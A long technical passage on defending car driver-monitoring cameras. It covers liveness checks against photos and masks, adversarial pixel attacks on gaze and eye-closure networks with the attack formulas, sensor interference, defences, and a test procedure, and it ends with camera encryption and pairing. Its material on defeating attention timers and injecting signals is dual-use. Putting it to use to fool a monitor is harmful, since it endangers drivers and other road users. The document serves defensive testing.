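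Ordinary camera sensors don't respond to short-wave infrared, so a car would need another, more expensive sensor. *Understanding Cross Domain Presentation Attack Detection for Visible Face Recognition* (2021) makes the same objection to extra sensors and proposes using infrared images only in training, to improve a detector that then runs on an ordinary camera. A carmaker could try something similar by training the detector with a laboratory sensor and selling the car with its usual camera.

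A standard cabin camera with lamps of one wavelength has to rely on subtler signs, such as texture and shading, which a neural network learns from examples. This adds little hardware cost. *VFPAD*, a dataset published by the Swiss research institute Idiap, contains 4,046 videos of 40 real people and 1,790 videos of fakes, including prints, screens and masks, all recorded inside a car. The camera was on the steering column, and the people wore different combinations of glasses, sunglasses and hats. The infrared lamps are off for about two seconds of each recording. Subtracting a frame taken with the lamps off from one taken with them on leaves mostly the light from the lamps, provided that the face and the sunlight haven't changed in between.

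Screens are fairly easy to detect in infrared because they emit visible light and look mostly dark to the camera, but masks are harder. In *DriveFace*, George, Luevano and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors for a border crossing, where an infrared camera looks into the car from outside. They trained the detectors on some kinds of fake and tested them on the same kinds or on others.

| Training fakes | Test fakes | Fakes accepted | Real faces rejected |
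|---|---|---|---|
| Prints and masks | Prints and masks | 0–4.4% | 0.9–6.5% |
| Prints | Masks | 52–92% | 0–1.6% |
| Masks | Prints | 37–71% | 0–3.4% |

The detector with the lowest average error on familiar kinds of fake (0.5 per cent) accepted 71 per cent of prints after training only on masks, the worst result of the six. A supplier's good test result may therefore be a poor guide to how a detector will handle the next kind of fake. A stricter threshold would catch more unfamiliar fakes but also reject more real people. The exact percentages may not apply to a cabin camera, which has an easier view than one that looks through a window, but its detector also has to learn from a limited set of fakes.

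### Depth

A depth camera measures the distance to each part of the face. One type, the time-of-flight camera, sends out light and measures how long it takes to return. The distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light. If the tip of the nose is 3 centimetres closer than the cheeks, its light returns 0.2 billionths of a second earlier, a difference that a flat picture lacks.

In a talk listed by the conference organiser AutoSens, the software company MulticoreWare described using such a sensor in the cabin. The sensor produces an ordinary infrared image as well as a map of distances, and the company considers it resilient to changing light. It could therefore replace the existing camera, but the maker would have to buy the new sensor and retrain its gaze model.

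A maker can get some of the same information from one ordinary camera. When a real head turns, the nose moves across the camera image by a different amount from the ears, whereas the landmarks on a flat picture all move as parts of one plane. This check needs only computing time, but it works only once the head turns.

Neither method detects a solid model of a face, because the model's nose has the right depth. Depth checks are best used to rule out flat fakes, and reflectance and movement checks to catch the rest.

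### Blinking, eye movement and pulse

A driver monitor already measures the eyelids, so a blink check needs no new hardware. Its main drawback is delay. If a driver blinks at random, 15 times a minute on average, the chance of seeing no blink in 10 seconds is 8 per cent. Waiting for 30 seconds reduces this to about 0.06 per cent. But people blink less when they concentrate. At five blinks a minute, a real driver has an 8 per cent chance of not blinking for 30 seconds.

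Eyes also make small, quick jumps between the things they look at, so a gaze that stays fixed for half a minute would be suspicious. The camera needs enough pixels across the eye to distinguish these movements from measurement noise. Sunglasses that block infrared defeat both the blink and eye-movement checks. A recording of a real face has natural blinks and eye movements, so a forged video on the camera's data link needs a different defence.

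A pulse check looks for small changes in the skin as blood flows through it. In ordinary light, each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the face. Software averages the colour over the forehead and cheeks, removes slow changes in lighting and looks for a rhythm of roughly 40 to 180 beats a minute. Ten seconds of video gives the pulse to within about 6 beats a minute, which is enough to show that a pulse is present.

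*A Survey On Anti-Spoofing Methods For Face Recognition with RGB Cameras* (2020) covers methods for consumer devices, including some based on blinking and pulse, and some aimed at masks. A phone user can hold still for a few seconds in decent light. In a car, the head shakes, and the shadows of trees and bridges change the face's brightness far more than the pulse does. An infrared camera also records no colour, and the pulse is fainter in infrared than in green light. A maker could add a colour camera, but it would be of little use at night. Heavy make-up or a beard can also hide the pulse, so failing to detect one is weak evidence of a fake.

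Even a perfect pulse reading would show only that the driver is alive, since a driver who is asleep or reading a message also has a pulse.

### Does the face fit the body and the road?

The system can also check whether the face belongs to the person in the seat. A camera with a wide enough view can confirm that there are shoulders at a plausible distance below the face and that the head moves with them. When the car brakes, a driver's head moves forward slightly and then back. The car already measures its own acceleration, so the software can check whether the head responds at the right moment.

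Ngan and colleagues found indirect evidence that the surroundings of a face help to detect fakes. They tested 82 algorithms on colour pictures, but not in cars. Several algorithms caught every photograph or screen when its edges and the person's hands were in view. When the researchers cropped the pictures to hide the edges and hands, every algorithm's error rate rose, some considerably. A driver monitor that crops the picture to the face before checking for a fake may discard some of its best evidence.

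Most cars also have sensors that detect whether someone is sitting in the driver's seat and wearing a belt. Using them costs nothing extra, and they can reveal an empty seat, but the sleeping driver behind a false face would pass both checks. Comparing the body with the face is more informative, but a thick coat, an unusual posture or a passenger leaning across can cause a mismatch.

The car can also compare the driver's gaze with events on the road. An attentive driver usually glances at a mirror before changing lanes, looks into a bend and notices a car cutting in. The road-facing camera detects the event, and the monitor checks whether the driver's eyes respond within a second or two.

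Suppose, using invented rates, that an attentive driver visibly responds to 80 per cent of such events and that a fake's gaze matches 10 per cent by chance. If misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is 0.2⁵, or 0.03 per cent, for the attentive driver and 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, for the fake. Five misses are therefore about 1,800 times as likely with the fake. A maker would have to measure the rates with real drivers, whose misses may come in clusters.

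Unlike the others, this check measures attention directly. If it mistakes a live driver for a fake because they have stared ahead for ten minutes without reacting to anything, the driver probably still needs the warning. It needs no new sensor if the two cameras can share data with accurate timing. It works poorly on an empty motorway, where few things happen and drivers are most likely to leave the steering to the car.

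Ngan and colleagues also combined the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms. The combination beat the best single algorithm on every kind of impersonation they tested. Combining different measurements, such as reflectance and body movement, may help more, because a fake that defeats one may not defeat the other. However, if the car raises an alarm whenever any check fails, each added check causes more false alarms. Six independent checks that each reject 1 per cent of real drivers would together reject almost 6 per cent.

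### Sunglasses, masks, darkness and different faces

**Sunglasses** look dark, but many let infrared through. Visage Technologies claims that its *visage|SDK automotive edition* gets clear infrared images of drivers wearing them, though this depends on the lenses. If the lenses block infrared, the monitor loses the blink and eye-movement checks but can still use skin reflectance, depth and the body. It should treat hidden eyes as missing evidence, because counting them as proof of a fake would penalise drivers for wearing sunglasses.

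Ngan and colleagues counted a protective face mask as an attack, because someone might wear one to avoid recognition. The best algorithms caught all the masks while rejecting 1 per cent of unmasked people. The same result would be a serious fault in a driver monitor, because it would reject real drivers, such as a nurse driving home in a surgical mask. A manufacturer that buys a detector built for face recognition has to find out what the supplier trained it to reject.

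In AAA's test, neither camera system was notably worse at night at noticing drivers who simply looked away. Low sun on the face slightly lengthened the time between warnings when the driver's head was up and only the eyes were lowered. A liveness check should therefore be tested at sunrise and sunset as well as at night.

An average error rate can be misleading because a detector may wrongly reject some groups of people more often than others. Ngan and colleagues set each algorithm to wrongly reject about 3 per cent of white men, then measured the rate for other groups. The rates differed by race and sex, but the pattern varied between algorithms. A maker therefore cannot use one detector's results to judge whether another is fair or to predict which drivers it will reject.

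Such differences can go unnoticed in small test groups. Of the people whose skin tone George and colleagues recorded, 51 had light skin, 11 medium and 6 dark. If a detector worked for all six people with dark skin, it could still fail for up to 39 per cent of dark-skinned people, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Thousands of pictures of the same six people would not narrow that range much.

### A familiar face may be asleep

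An identity check tests whether the driver is a particular person. In July 2026, *Tesla app code shows cabin camera identity check for FSD* (Jadhav, 2026) reported on code for such a check. If the face did not match an approved driver profile, the car could refuse to start Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driving assistance, and send an alert to the owner's phone. The code shows what Tesla is working on, but the feature may change or never appear.

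Identity, liveness and attention are separate questions, and each can have a different answer:

| Who or what the camera sees | Approved person? | Alive? | Attentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner, asleep | Yes | Yes | No |
| A photograph of the owner | Appears so | No | Appears so |
| A friend who is watching the road | No | Yes | Yes |

An identity check would stop the friend, the only safe driver in the table. It could help against a generic false face that matches nobody's profile, but a likeness of the owner might pass unless the car also checked for liveness. A lifelike mask that leaves the wearer's eyes showing is a serious problem for a bank, but not necessarily for a driver monitor, because the monitor still measures the wearer's real gaze.

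Identity checks also sometimes reject the right person. In the border tests by George and colleagues, the best face-recognition model failed to confirm about 4 per cent of genuine matches when set to accept 1 per cent of false ones. An in-car camera has a clearer view and records the same few drivers every day, so it should do better. In Europe, the distraction warning itself is not allowed to identify the driver, so a maker would have to build the identity check as a separate function and justify the extra personal data.

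### Responding to a suspected fake

A car that detects a possible fake can warn the driver, request another signal, withhold assistance or slow to a stop. It needs more evidence for responses that would do more harm if the driver were real.

A warning irritates an honest driver only briefly, so the car can give one on fairly weak evidence. However, it does little to stop a driver who expects it, and honest drivers who get frequent false warnings learn to ignore the real ones.

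**Asking for another signal** gives better evidence. The car might ask the driver to press a button or to grip the wheel, which a touch sensor in the rim can confirm. Some phone liveness checks ask the user to blink or turn their head, but a car should not ask anyone to look away from the road. A response shows that someone was awake at that moment, but not that they are watching the road. A driver can respond each time and go back to a film. The car should therefore keep treating the camera evidence as suspect after one successful response, and ask again sooner if that evidence hasn't improved.

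**Withholding assistance** is safest before the car starts steering, because the driver is already in control. Withdrawing it suddenly after that could leave nobody in control. AAA recommended disabling assistance for the rest of the drive after too many first warnings within a set period, even if the driver responds to each one. In its tests, drivers received dozens of warnings from the camera systems in ten minutes, but assistance stayed available because they looked up every time. A lockout would make that behaviour much less attractive, but the car would need to give the driver time to take over first.

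**Slowing to a stop** is for a driver who doesn't respond. From 100 km/h, a gentle deceleration of 2 metres per second squared takes 14 seconds and 193 metres. The car should switch on its hazard lights and, if it can do so safely, leave the traffic lane, since a stationary car on a motorway is dangerous. Continuing with a sleeping driver may be worse than stopping, but it would be very hard to justify a stop made only because the driver's glasses interfered with the camera's view.

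Suppose a car detects a possible fake once every 100 minutes and asks the driver to grip the wheel. If honest drivers miss one request in a thousand, and the car stops each time, it will stop wrongly once every 1,667 hours of assisted driving. In a million cars that each use assistance for an hour a day, that is 600 wrongful stops daily. The car should therefore repeat the request, more loudly and in more than one way, before slowing down. If the driver takes the wheel at any point, the car can hand over control and keep the assistance off until the next trip.

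## Testing the system against altered images and sensor interference

Liveness detection is meant to catch fake faces. It helps much less when the face is real but something has altered the image, because the blinks, depth and pulse are all genuine. To test a driver monitor against this, testers have to alter images themselves and measure how the car responds.

### How small changes add up

Training adjusts a network's internal settings to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. An attacker can leave the settings alone and adjust the picture to increase the loss. The simplest way takes one step:

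x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

- x is the original picture and x' the altered one.
- L is the loss, for example the angle between the estimated gaze and the true gaze.
- ∇L is the gradient, a list showing how much L would change if each pixel became slightly brighter.
- sign keeps only the direction of each entry, so a pixel gets +1, −1 or, if it has no effect, 0.
- ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel, often given in brightness levels from 0 to 255.

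To pull the gaze estimate towards a chosen target, the attacker defines L as the angle between the two and replaces the plus sign with a minus.

Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels and changing any one pixel by one level moves the gaze estimate by 0.001 degrees. Changing every pixel by 2 levels in the attacker's preferred direction moves the estimate by 10,000 × 2 × 0.001 = 20 degrees. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out and the typical shift is only 0.2 degrees. Real networks are less regular, but the example shows why a monitor that works on noisy pictures may still fail under attack.

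In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked the model that OpenPilot, a Level 2 system, uses to estimate the distance to the car ahead from a road-facing camera. For cars within 20 metres, random noise changed the estimate by 0.3 metres on average, while the strongest calculated attack changed it by 34.45 metres.

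That attack repeats the step many times:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ)))

Here k counts the steps, x₀ is the original picture and α is the size of each step, usually much smaller than ε. Clip keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. The attacker recalculates the gradient at each step because the network's response changes as the picture does.

Both formulas require the model's internal settings. An attacker without them can compute the changes on a substitute model and hope they also work on the real one. The attacker also has to change pixels between the camera and the model, and someone with that access could replace the whole video. These attacks are therefore mainly a stress test for a driver monitor. A more realistic attack uses a physical object, which alters only part of the picture and has to keep working as the driver moves.

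Testers also have to define a successful attack, since any alteration changes an angle slightly. *UniAda* (2026) describes the usual rule, that an attack succeeds if it changes the output by more than a preset threshold. In its example, an imperceptible alteration changed a steering angle from 0.1 to 21 degrees. For the European distraction warning, the threshold could be the shift that takes the gaze out of Area 3.

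### Attacks on eye-closure and gaze models

In *Robust SleepNets*, Alparslan and Kim (2021) attacked two small networks that judge whether a person's eyes are open or closed, one from close-up pictures of eyes and the other from whole faces. They used the one-step and repeated attacks, as well as DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that reverses the answer. They then retrained the networks using adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures with correct labels to the training set, and attacked the networks again.

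| Accuracy | Eye model | Eye model, retrained | Face model | Face model, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95% | – | 90% | – |
| One-step attack | 52.2% | 54.5% | 49.3% | 49.3% |
| Repeated attack | 81.7% | 81.7% | 79.2% | 81.0% |
| DeepFool | 55.7% | 55.1% | 62.5% | 52.6% |

The one-step attack made both models no more useful than guessing, which would be right about half the time. Adversarial training barely helped and sometimes made the results worse.

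The repeated attack should normally be at least as strong as the one-step attack, but here it was much weaker. Alparslan and Kim suggest that the repeated attack cannot easily alter a small area such as an eyelid. They also acknowledge that they generated the attacks in greyscale to save time, which might change the results. It seems more likely that the attack was badly tuned, so the 80 per cent figures are poor evidence of robustness.

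Accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes the models made. The study repeated its tests with models trained on randomly shifted and rotated pictures, so in total it retrained four models against the one-step attack. For three of them, the reported scores match those of a model that gives every picture the same answer. If that answer was "open", the monitor would dangerously miss every sleeping driver, while if it was "closed", the monitor would warn every driver constantly and owners would probably soon take the car back to the dealer.

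In *Vulnerability of Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to make four published gaze-estimation networks report directions 45 degrees up or down and 45 degrees to one side. When they changed images by up to 64 brightness levels, the reported direction differed from the target by an average of 0.60 degrees for the most vulnerable network and between 0.6 and 3.2 degrees for two others. On one person's pictures, changes of at most 4 levels brought the most vulnerable network's estimates to within 1.3 degrees of the target.

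The fourth network, CA-Net, had an attack error of about 37 degrees. Xu and colleagues concluded that it was robust, but the attack may have failed to find changes that would fool it. CA-Net takes the face and both eyes as separate inputs, and the team attacked each one independently. Allowing larger changes hardly helped, which is a warning sign because an attacker who can change a picture a great deal should eventually succeed. Researchers would need to try a different attack to find out whether CA-Net is robust.

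The team also tested a patch pasted digitally onto the face. Its attack error was 10 degrees, and smoothing the pattern to make it less conspicuous raised the error to between 18 and 38 degrees. They expected a printed patch to work less well than a digital one. None of the pictures came from an infrared cabin camera.

More recent work on these models has mostly measured other things. *SecureGaze*, for instance, dealt with backdoors. *Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification* (2026) reports 99.1 per cent accuracy at telling open eyes from closed ones. Its test pictures varied in lighting and head position, so the result is useful evidence about ordinary driving. The drop from 95 to 52 per cent in the older study shows why it is not evidence about deliberate attacks.

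Some gaze models make large errors even without an attack. *Gaze4HRI* (2026) tested models with the head and eyes pointing in different directions, and one model's error grew by almost a full degree for each extra degree of difference. A driver with head up and eyes lowered creates this difference, so testers need to measure the error on unaltered images before they attribute it to an attack.

### From frames to warnings

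Because the monitor uses timers, the share of frames that an attack changes is not the share of warnings it prevents. Suppose a driver looks into their lap and an attack makes 1 frame in 10 read as attentive. At 30 frames a second, the 3.5 seconds before the compulsory warning contain 105 frames. If one attentive frame resets the timer, the chance of at least one reset is

1 − 0.9¹⁰⁵ = 99.998%

A timer that resets only after several attentive frames in a row is much harder to fool. The third column below assumes that the frames are independent. In the last column, the attack also changes 1 frame in 10, but in bursts of 15 frames, each followed by 135 normal ones.

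| Attentive frames in a row needed for a reset | Duration | Chance of a reset, independent frames | Chance of a reset, bursts of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 s | 99.998% | 79% |
| 2 | 0.07 s | 62% | 78% |
| 3 | 0.1 s | 9% | 77% |
| 15 | 0.5 s | Less than 1 in a trillion | 61% |

The burst column is closer to reality because consecutive frames show nearly the same face in nearly the same light, so an attack that works on one will usually work on the next. The attack may then fail for several seconds because the driver has turned slightly. In this example the half-second rule fails in three glances out of five, but assuming that frames are independent makes it look almost perfect.

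A timer could instead pause during attentive frames and resume afterwards. It would reach 105 inattentive frames after about 117 frames in total, or up to 120 if those included a whole burst, so the warning would come at most half a second late. The maker could set a lower count to stay within the legal limit. But a driver's brief, real glance at the road would not reset the timer, so the driver would hear more warnings.

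Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found a similar effect in road-facing cameras. They tried published attacks on four commercial car models, and the attacks failed in 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car. One likely reason is that these cars store a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while one that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once.

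If ten moments are independent, an attack with a 90 per cent chance of hiding a sign at each moment has only a 35 per cent chance of hiding it at all ten (0.9¹⁰). An attack with a 10 per cent chance of creating a false sign at each moment has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Fooling a timer that resets on one attentive frame is like the second, easier task, because the attacker needs to succeed only once. Some hiding attacks that had scored 50 to 90 per cent under older measures dropped to 6.6 per cent or less when Wang and colleagues took the system's memory into account. But the two combinations that did work on the commercial cars worked every time, so a low average success rate does not show that a particular car is safe.

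Driving scores can also vary erratically with the share of camera frames affected. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, attacked the cameras of two self-driving systems in a simulator and scored each drive out of 100. Under severe simulated electromagnetic interference, one system scored 0.3 when every frame was affected, 100 when every fourth frame was affected, and 21.6 when only every eleventh frame, or about two frames a second, was affected.

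Sahu and colleagues attribute the irregular pattern to where the distortion falls in the picture. Chance probably also played a part, since they used a single 1,130-metre route and the other system sometimes scored higher under attack than without it. Testing only the most frequent or most severe interference could miss a dangerous case.

### Interference with the sensor

Signal injection exploits the way a camera reads and transmits an image, which most sensors do one row at a time. The attacker does not need the model's gradient.

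Electromagnetic interference enters through the cable between the sensor and the computer, which acts as an unintended aerial. A strong enough signal can corrupt pixel values or make whole rows disappear. In a colour camera, each pixel records only red, green or blue, in a pattern that alternates from row to row. When rows go missing, the computer assigns the wrong colours to the rows around the gap, and coloured strips appear in the picture.

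In *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, Liao, Yan and colleagues simulated these strips on 10,000 road pictures and tested three models that detect vehicles. On motorways, the standard detection score fell by 22 per cent with one to six strips, 53 per cent with seven to twelve, and 71 per cent with thirteen to twenty. In city streets it fell by 10, 36 and 59 per cent. The models also mark where the car can safely drive, and their score for this fell by at most 14 per cent. In one case, however, a model began to mark the lane for oncoming traffic as safe, a serious mistake that an average score can hide.

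The team compared their simulation with 300 pictures from real attacks and found no statistically significant difference in how much the detectors' performance dropped. This supports the simulation, although the test could have missed a real difference.

An attacker can also use light to exploit the same row-by-row reading. A light that flickers fast enough is on while the sensor exposes some rows and off while it exposes others, which puts a stripe across the picture. In *L-HAWK*, Liu, Liu and colleagues used a laser to make such a stripe and combined it with a printed patch. The patch has little effect on its own, but when the stripe also appears, the model makes the mistake the attacker intended. The attacker can therefore choose which passing car to target.

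In trials with a moving car, the attack had an average success rate of 91.9 per cent at hiding objects or creating false ones. This figure covers only the best run of 50 consecutive frames in about 300, or 1.7 seconds out of 10. Across all usable frames at 50 km/h, the attack hid an object in 84 per cent and created a false one in 52 per cent. The best run is the more relevant measure for a driver monitor whose timer resets only after sustained attention, because one good run is enough to reset it.

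Both studies concern road-facing cameras. Many cabin cameras record infrared brightness without colour, so missing rows would distort the face differently, and the effect on a gaze estimate could be larger or smaller. Electromagnetic interference is a more plausible attack on a cabin camera than a laser, because it needs no line of sight, while a laser would have to reach the inward-facing lens through a window. Neither study gives much reason to think that an attacker could control a gaze estimate precisely. The system is more likely to lose the face or detect it unreliably. How the car responds to this is a design choice that testers should check.

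### What the defences gain and cost

Chen, Wang and colleagues compared several defences on the same distance model. The table shows the average error under the repeated attack. A positive error is dangerous because it makes the car ahead seem further away than it is, while a negative error makes it seem closer.

| Defence | Error within 20 m | Error at 60–80 m | Extra time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
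| None | 34.45 m | 8.49 m | None |
| Blurring | 25.57 m | 2.20 m | About 20 ms |
| Fewer brightness levels | 28.87 m | 0.94 m | About 20 ms |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 5.04 m | −21.25 m | About 20 ms |
| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | 5.84 m | 1.47 m | None |
| Rebuilding the picture with a diffusion model | 4.98 m | −3.77 m | 1–2 s |

**Input filtering** changes the picture before the model receives it, to try to destroy the attacker's pattern. Random changes worked well at close range but made distant cars seem more than 20 metres closer than they were. They did the same to pictures with harmless random noise, so the filter itself caused most of that error. Eyes are small in a cabin picture, so a filter that blurs an attack may also blur the pupil. A camera running at 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame. Even a simple filter would take more than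 half of that time, and rebuilding the picture would take as long as 30 to 60 frames.

Filters also fail to stop some attacks. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested colour changes, smoothing and random noise as defences against an attack on driving planners, the software that chooses a car's path. The attack succeeded every time against each defence, although the planners recovered part of their driving score.

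**Adversarial training** adds no delay while the car is driving, and Chen, Wang and colleagues consider it the most practical option. Its benefit depends on the attacks in the training set. In a separate test on stop signs, a model trained only on sticker-like attacks scored 41 per cent against the one-step attack, compared with 73 per cent for the undefended model. Training on a mixture of attacks avoided this drop. However, the distance model trained on a mixture had an average error of −43 metres for distant cars when the images contained random noise. Its errors under the other three attacks were below 1.5 metres at that range, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

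In tests by Xu and colleagues, adversarial training raised the gaze error on normal pictures from 2.46 to 2.67 degrees in one model and from 10.9 to 15.5 degrees in another, but reduced it in a third. When pictures were altered by up to 16 brightness levels, the second model's error was 24.5 degrees after training, compared with 57.7 before. This is a large improvement, but an error of 24.5 degrees could still make a driver who is looking at their lap appear to be looking at the windscreen. Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training cut the success of their laser attack from 94.4 to 41.6 per cent but also lowered the model's normal detection score from 45.4 to 34.5.

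A second sensor adds to the system's cost. In-cabin radar, for example, cost US$30 to 40 a car in early 2025, according to Microwave Journal. Radar can detect breathing and movement whatever happens to the camera image, so it could show that someone is in the seat when the camera has lost their face. It cannot detect where the driver is looking.

An extra sensor also helps little if the software doesn't check the sensors against each other. Sahu and colleagues attacked only the cameras in their simulations, and the other sensors worked normally. One system's score still fell from 100 to 0.13 when blur affected every frame. The other system, which had a separate safety controller, generally lost fewer points but drove so cautiously that it ran out of time even without an attack.

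Shielding the cable reduces the interference that reaches it, and cars already need some shielding to meet electromagnetic compatibility rules, but those rules deal with accidental interference. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite earlier experiments in which equipment with compliant shielding and filtering remained vulnerable. They don't give a figure for how much protection extra shielding would add, so a manufacturer has to measure that on its own wiring.

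**Detecting the interference** may be cheaper. Many sensors have a few pixels under a permanent cover, which the camera uses to set its black level. Their readings should stay nearly constant whatever is in front of the lens, so Zhang and colleagues treat an unusually high one as a sign of interference. Let N(v) be the probability that normal noise is at most v, θ the alarm threshold and δ the amount that the attack adds. If the attack affects r rows and the noise in each is independent, the chance that it escapes detection is

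N(θ − δ)ʳ

An attack with a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection in one row has only a 0.5 per cent chance of escaping it across 50 rows. But checking more rows also makes false alarms more likely. If normal noise crosses the threshold in one row out of a thousand, a camera with 800 rows will raise a false alarm in 55 per cent of its frames, so the threshold has to be much stricter or the alarm has to require several rows to cross it.

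In laboratory tests, the detector's best equal error rate was 2.7 per cent, meaning that it missed 2.7 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged the same share of normal pictures. At 30 frames a second, deciding on each frame separately would produce a false alarm roughly every 1.2 seconds, so a car would have to combine evidence from many frames. The method needs no new hardware, but it would miss a laser, because light from outside does not reach the covered pixels.

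Other detectors search the picture itself for artefacts. Sahu and colleagues built one that compares overlapping cameras and successive frames. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds for each on a workstation graphics card, but it had been trained on the same three kinds of attack used in the test. A general anomaly detector not trained on these attacks separated blurred pictures from normal ones but largely failed on the other two kinds. A monitor with one cabin camera would also have no overlapping view to compare.

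Other artefact detectors perform similarly well on the attacks they were designed to catch. Three existing patch detectors caught the laser-activated patch at least 99 per cent of the time while the laser was on, but less than 5 per cent while it was off, and Liu and colleagues considered them too slow for real-time use. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, 2025) reports that a detector for an infrared attack achieved an F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, of up to 99 per cent. That attack did not target a driver monitor, but cabin cameras also use near-infrared light, so the approach is worth testing on them.

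### A test procedure

Most of these results come from tests in which the attacker did not know about the defence. Chen, Wang and colleagues appear to have used images altered to fool the original model. Sahu and colleagues state that their attackers had no knowledge of the detector, and argue that evading it would take very precise electromagnetic or acoustic signals. This is plausible for interference from outside the car, but not for a driver who can try a new object every day. A manufacturer's own tests should therefore include attackers who know about the defence or can make repeated attempts to evade it.

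1. Fix the attack budget before testing. For digital attacks, this means the largest change to a pixel, the part of the picture the attacker may alter, the number of steps and how much the attacker knows about the model. For physical attacks, it means the size of the object and the hours of work allowed. If the team changes the budget after seeing the results, it can make almost any system pass or fail.

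2. Check that the attack works. Run it with a budget of zero to measure ordinary errors, including those with the head up and the eyes lowered, and replace it with random noise of the same size as a control. Then increase the budget until the model fails. If it never fails, or the repeated attack does worse than the one-step attack, the testers should repair the attack before they credit the defence.

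3. Give the attacker the defence. If the system includes a detector, the attacker should minimise both the attack error and the detector's suspicion:

   total loss = attack error + λ × detector score

   where λ sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. The testers should try several values. If a filter makes random changes, the attacker should average the gradient over many of them, because a pattern that survives most versions will usually survive the next.

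4. Measure the whole system. Feed complete recordings, not separate frames, through the production software with its timers running. Record the share of long glances into the lap that produce no warning in time, the delay when a warning does come, and the longest run of falsely attentive frames. Also record false warnings for attentive drivers and what the car does when it loses the face. Vary how often the interference occurs as well as its strength, and repeat each test from different starting moments.

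5. Repeat the strongest attacks in a real cabin, with the production camera, lamps and windows. Several people of different heights should look at marked points, with and without the altered object, by day and by night. The car should be parked, or on a closed track with a second person able to take control. Tests with lasers or strong radio signals belong in a specialist laboratory, because they can injure people or disrupt other equipment.

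A digital attack often weakens in the cabin. If it fails there, the team should find out why before dismissing it. An attack that failed because its ink was invisible to the infrared camera may succeed with another material, whereas one that failed because the timer ignored short bursts was stopped by a defence that the maker controls. The recordings are worth keeping in either case, because a later software update could change the timer or the model, and the team can rerun the attacks before releasing it.

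## What encryption and authentication protect, and what they do not

Cryptography is the main defence against an attacker who can reach the camera's cable and replace the video. Encryption hides data from anyone who lacks the key. Authentication shows that data came from a holder of the key and that nobody has changed it since.

Encryption alone does not prevent tampering. In a common method called counter mode, the sender combines each bit of the picture, p, with a bit from a secret, random-looking stream, s:

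c = p ⊕ s

where ⊕ gives 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. The receiver combines c with the same stream to recover p. Suppose a dark pixel has a brightness of 20 out of 255, which is 00010100 in binary, and the stream is 10110010. The camera sends 10100110. If an attacker flips the first bit on the cable, the receiver recovers 10010100, or 148, a fairly bright pixel. The attacker did not need the key. Someone who also knows the original picture can turn it into any other picture, p′, by sending c ⊕ p ⊕ p′.

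Authentication would reveal a change to the camera's images, but otherwise it shows only that the right camera took them. If there is a photograph of an attentive driver in front of the lens, the video of that photograph will pass authentication. Similarly, a manufacturer's signature on a gaze model shows who released the file, but a model with a backdoor can still have a valid signature.

The data passes through several places where someone could interfere with it, and each needs its own control:

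| Where | Control | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera connection | Pairing | A substitute camera or video player | A false face in front of the real camera |
| Camera cable | Tag and counter on each frame | Altered or replayed video | Interference inside the sensor |
| Computer | Secure start-up | Altered software | Flaws in the genuine software |
| Model file | Signature | A swapped or edited model | A backdoor that was there at signing |
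| Car's network | Tag and counter on each message | A forged report of attention | A wrong report from the real monitor |
| Software update | Signature and version check | Tampered or outdated software | A bad update that the maker signed |
| Stored data | Encryption | Reading the memory of a scrapped car | Misuse by staff who have access |

### Pairing the camera with the computer

Many car cameras send their pictures in a format called CSI-2, developed by the MIPI Alliance, an industry body that writes specifications for connecting chips. MIPI Alliance (2024) announced a common set of security specifications for this format in October of that year. As MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* explains, the protection runs from the sensor chip to the processor that uses the pictures. Any chips in between that only relay the data don't have to be trusted. There are four specifications:

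| Specification | Version | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Camera Security | 1.0 | Identifies the components and sets up secure sessions |
| Camera Security Profiles | 1.0 | Defines common settings so that different makers' parts work together |
| Camera Service Extensions (CSE) | 2.0, April 2024 | Protects the pictures |
| Command and Control Interface Service Extensions (CCISE) | 1.0, December 2025 | Protects the commands sent to the camera |

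Pairing relies on an existing protocol called SPDM, which according to MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSI-2 Security Forum Kicks Off 2023 Education Program* is itself based on TLS, the protocol that secures websites. With certificates, it works roughly like this:

1. The camera sends a certificate, a file that contains its public key and carries its manufacturer's signature.
2. The computer checks the signature and sends the camera a random number.
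3. The camera signs the number with its private key, which never leaves the chip, and the computer checks the result with the public key. A recording of an earlier reply fails because the number is new.
4. The two devices agree on session keys, which they use until the car switches off.

MIPI Alliance also describes a simpler option in which both devices hold the same secret key from the start, so the computer doesn't have to verify a chain of certificates. This suits a camera with little computing power, but somebody has to put that key into both devices without leaking it.

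A valid certificate shows that the camera is genuine, not that it belongs in this car. An attacker could buy a second camera of the same model, connect it and point it at anything. The computer should therefore also store the identity of the camera it was paired with and reject any other until an authorised workshop registers it.

The commands sent to the camera need protection too. If an attacker could make the sensor overexpose every picture or send a built-in test pattern, the camera would authenticate the useless video like any other. The specification for protecting these commands is the newest of the four, so a car designed before 2026 may well lack this protection.

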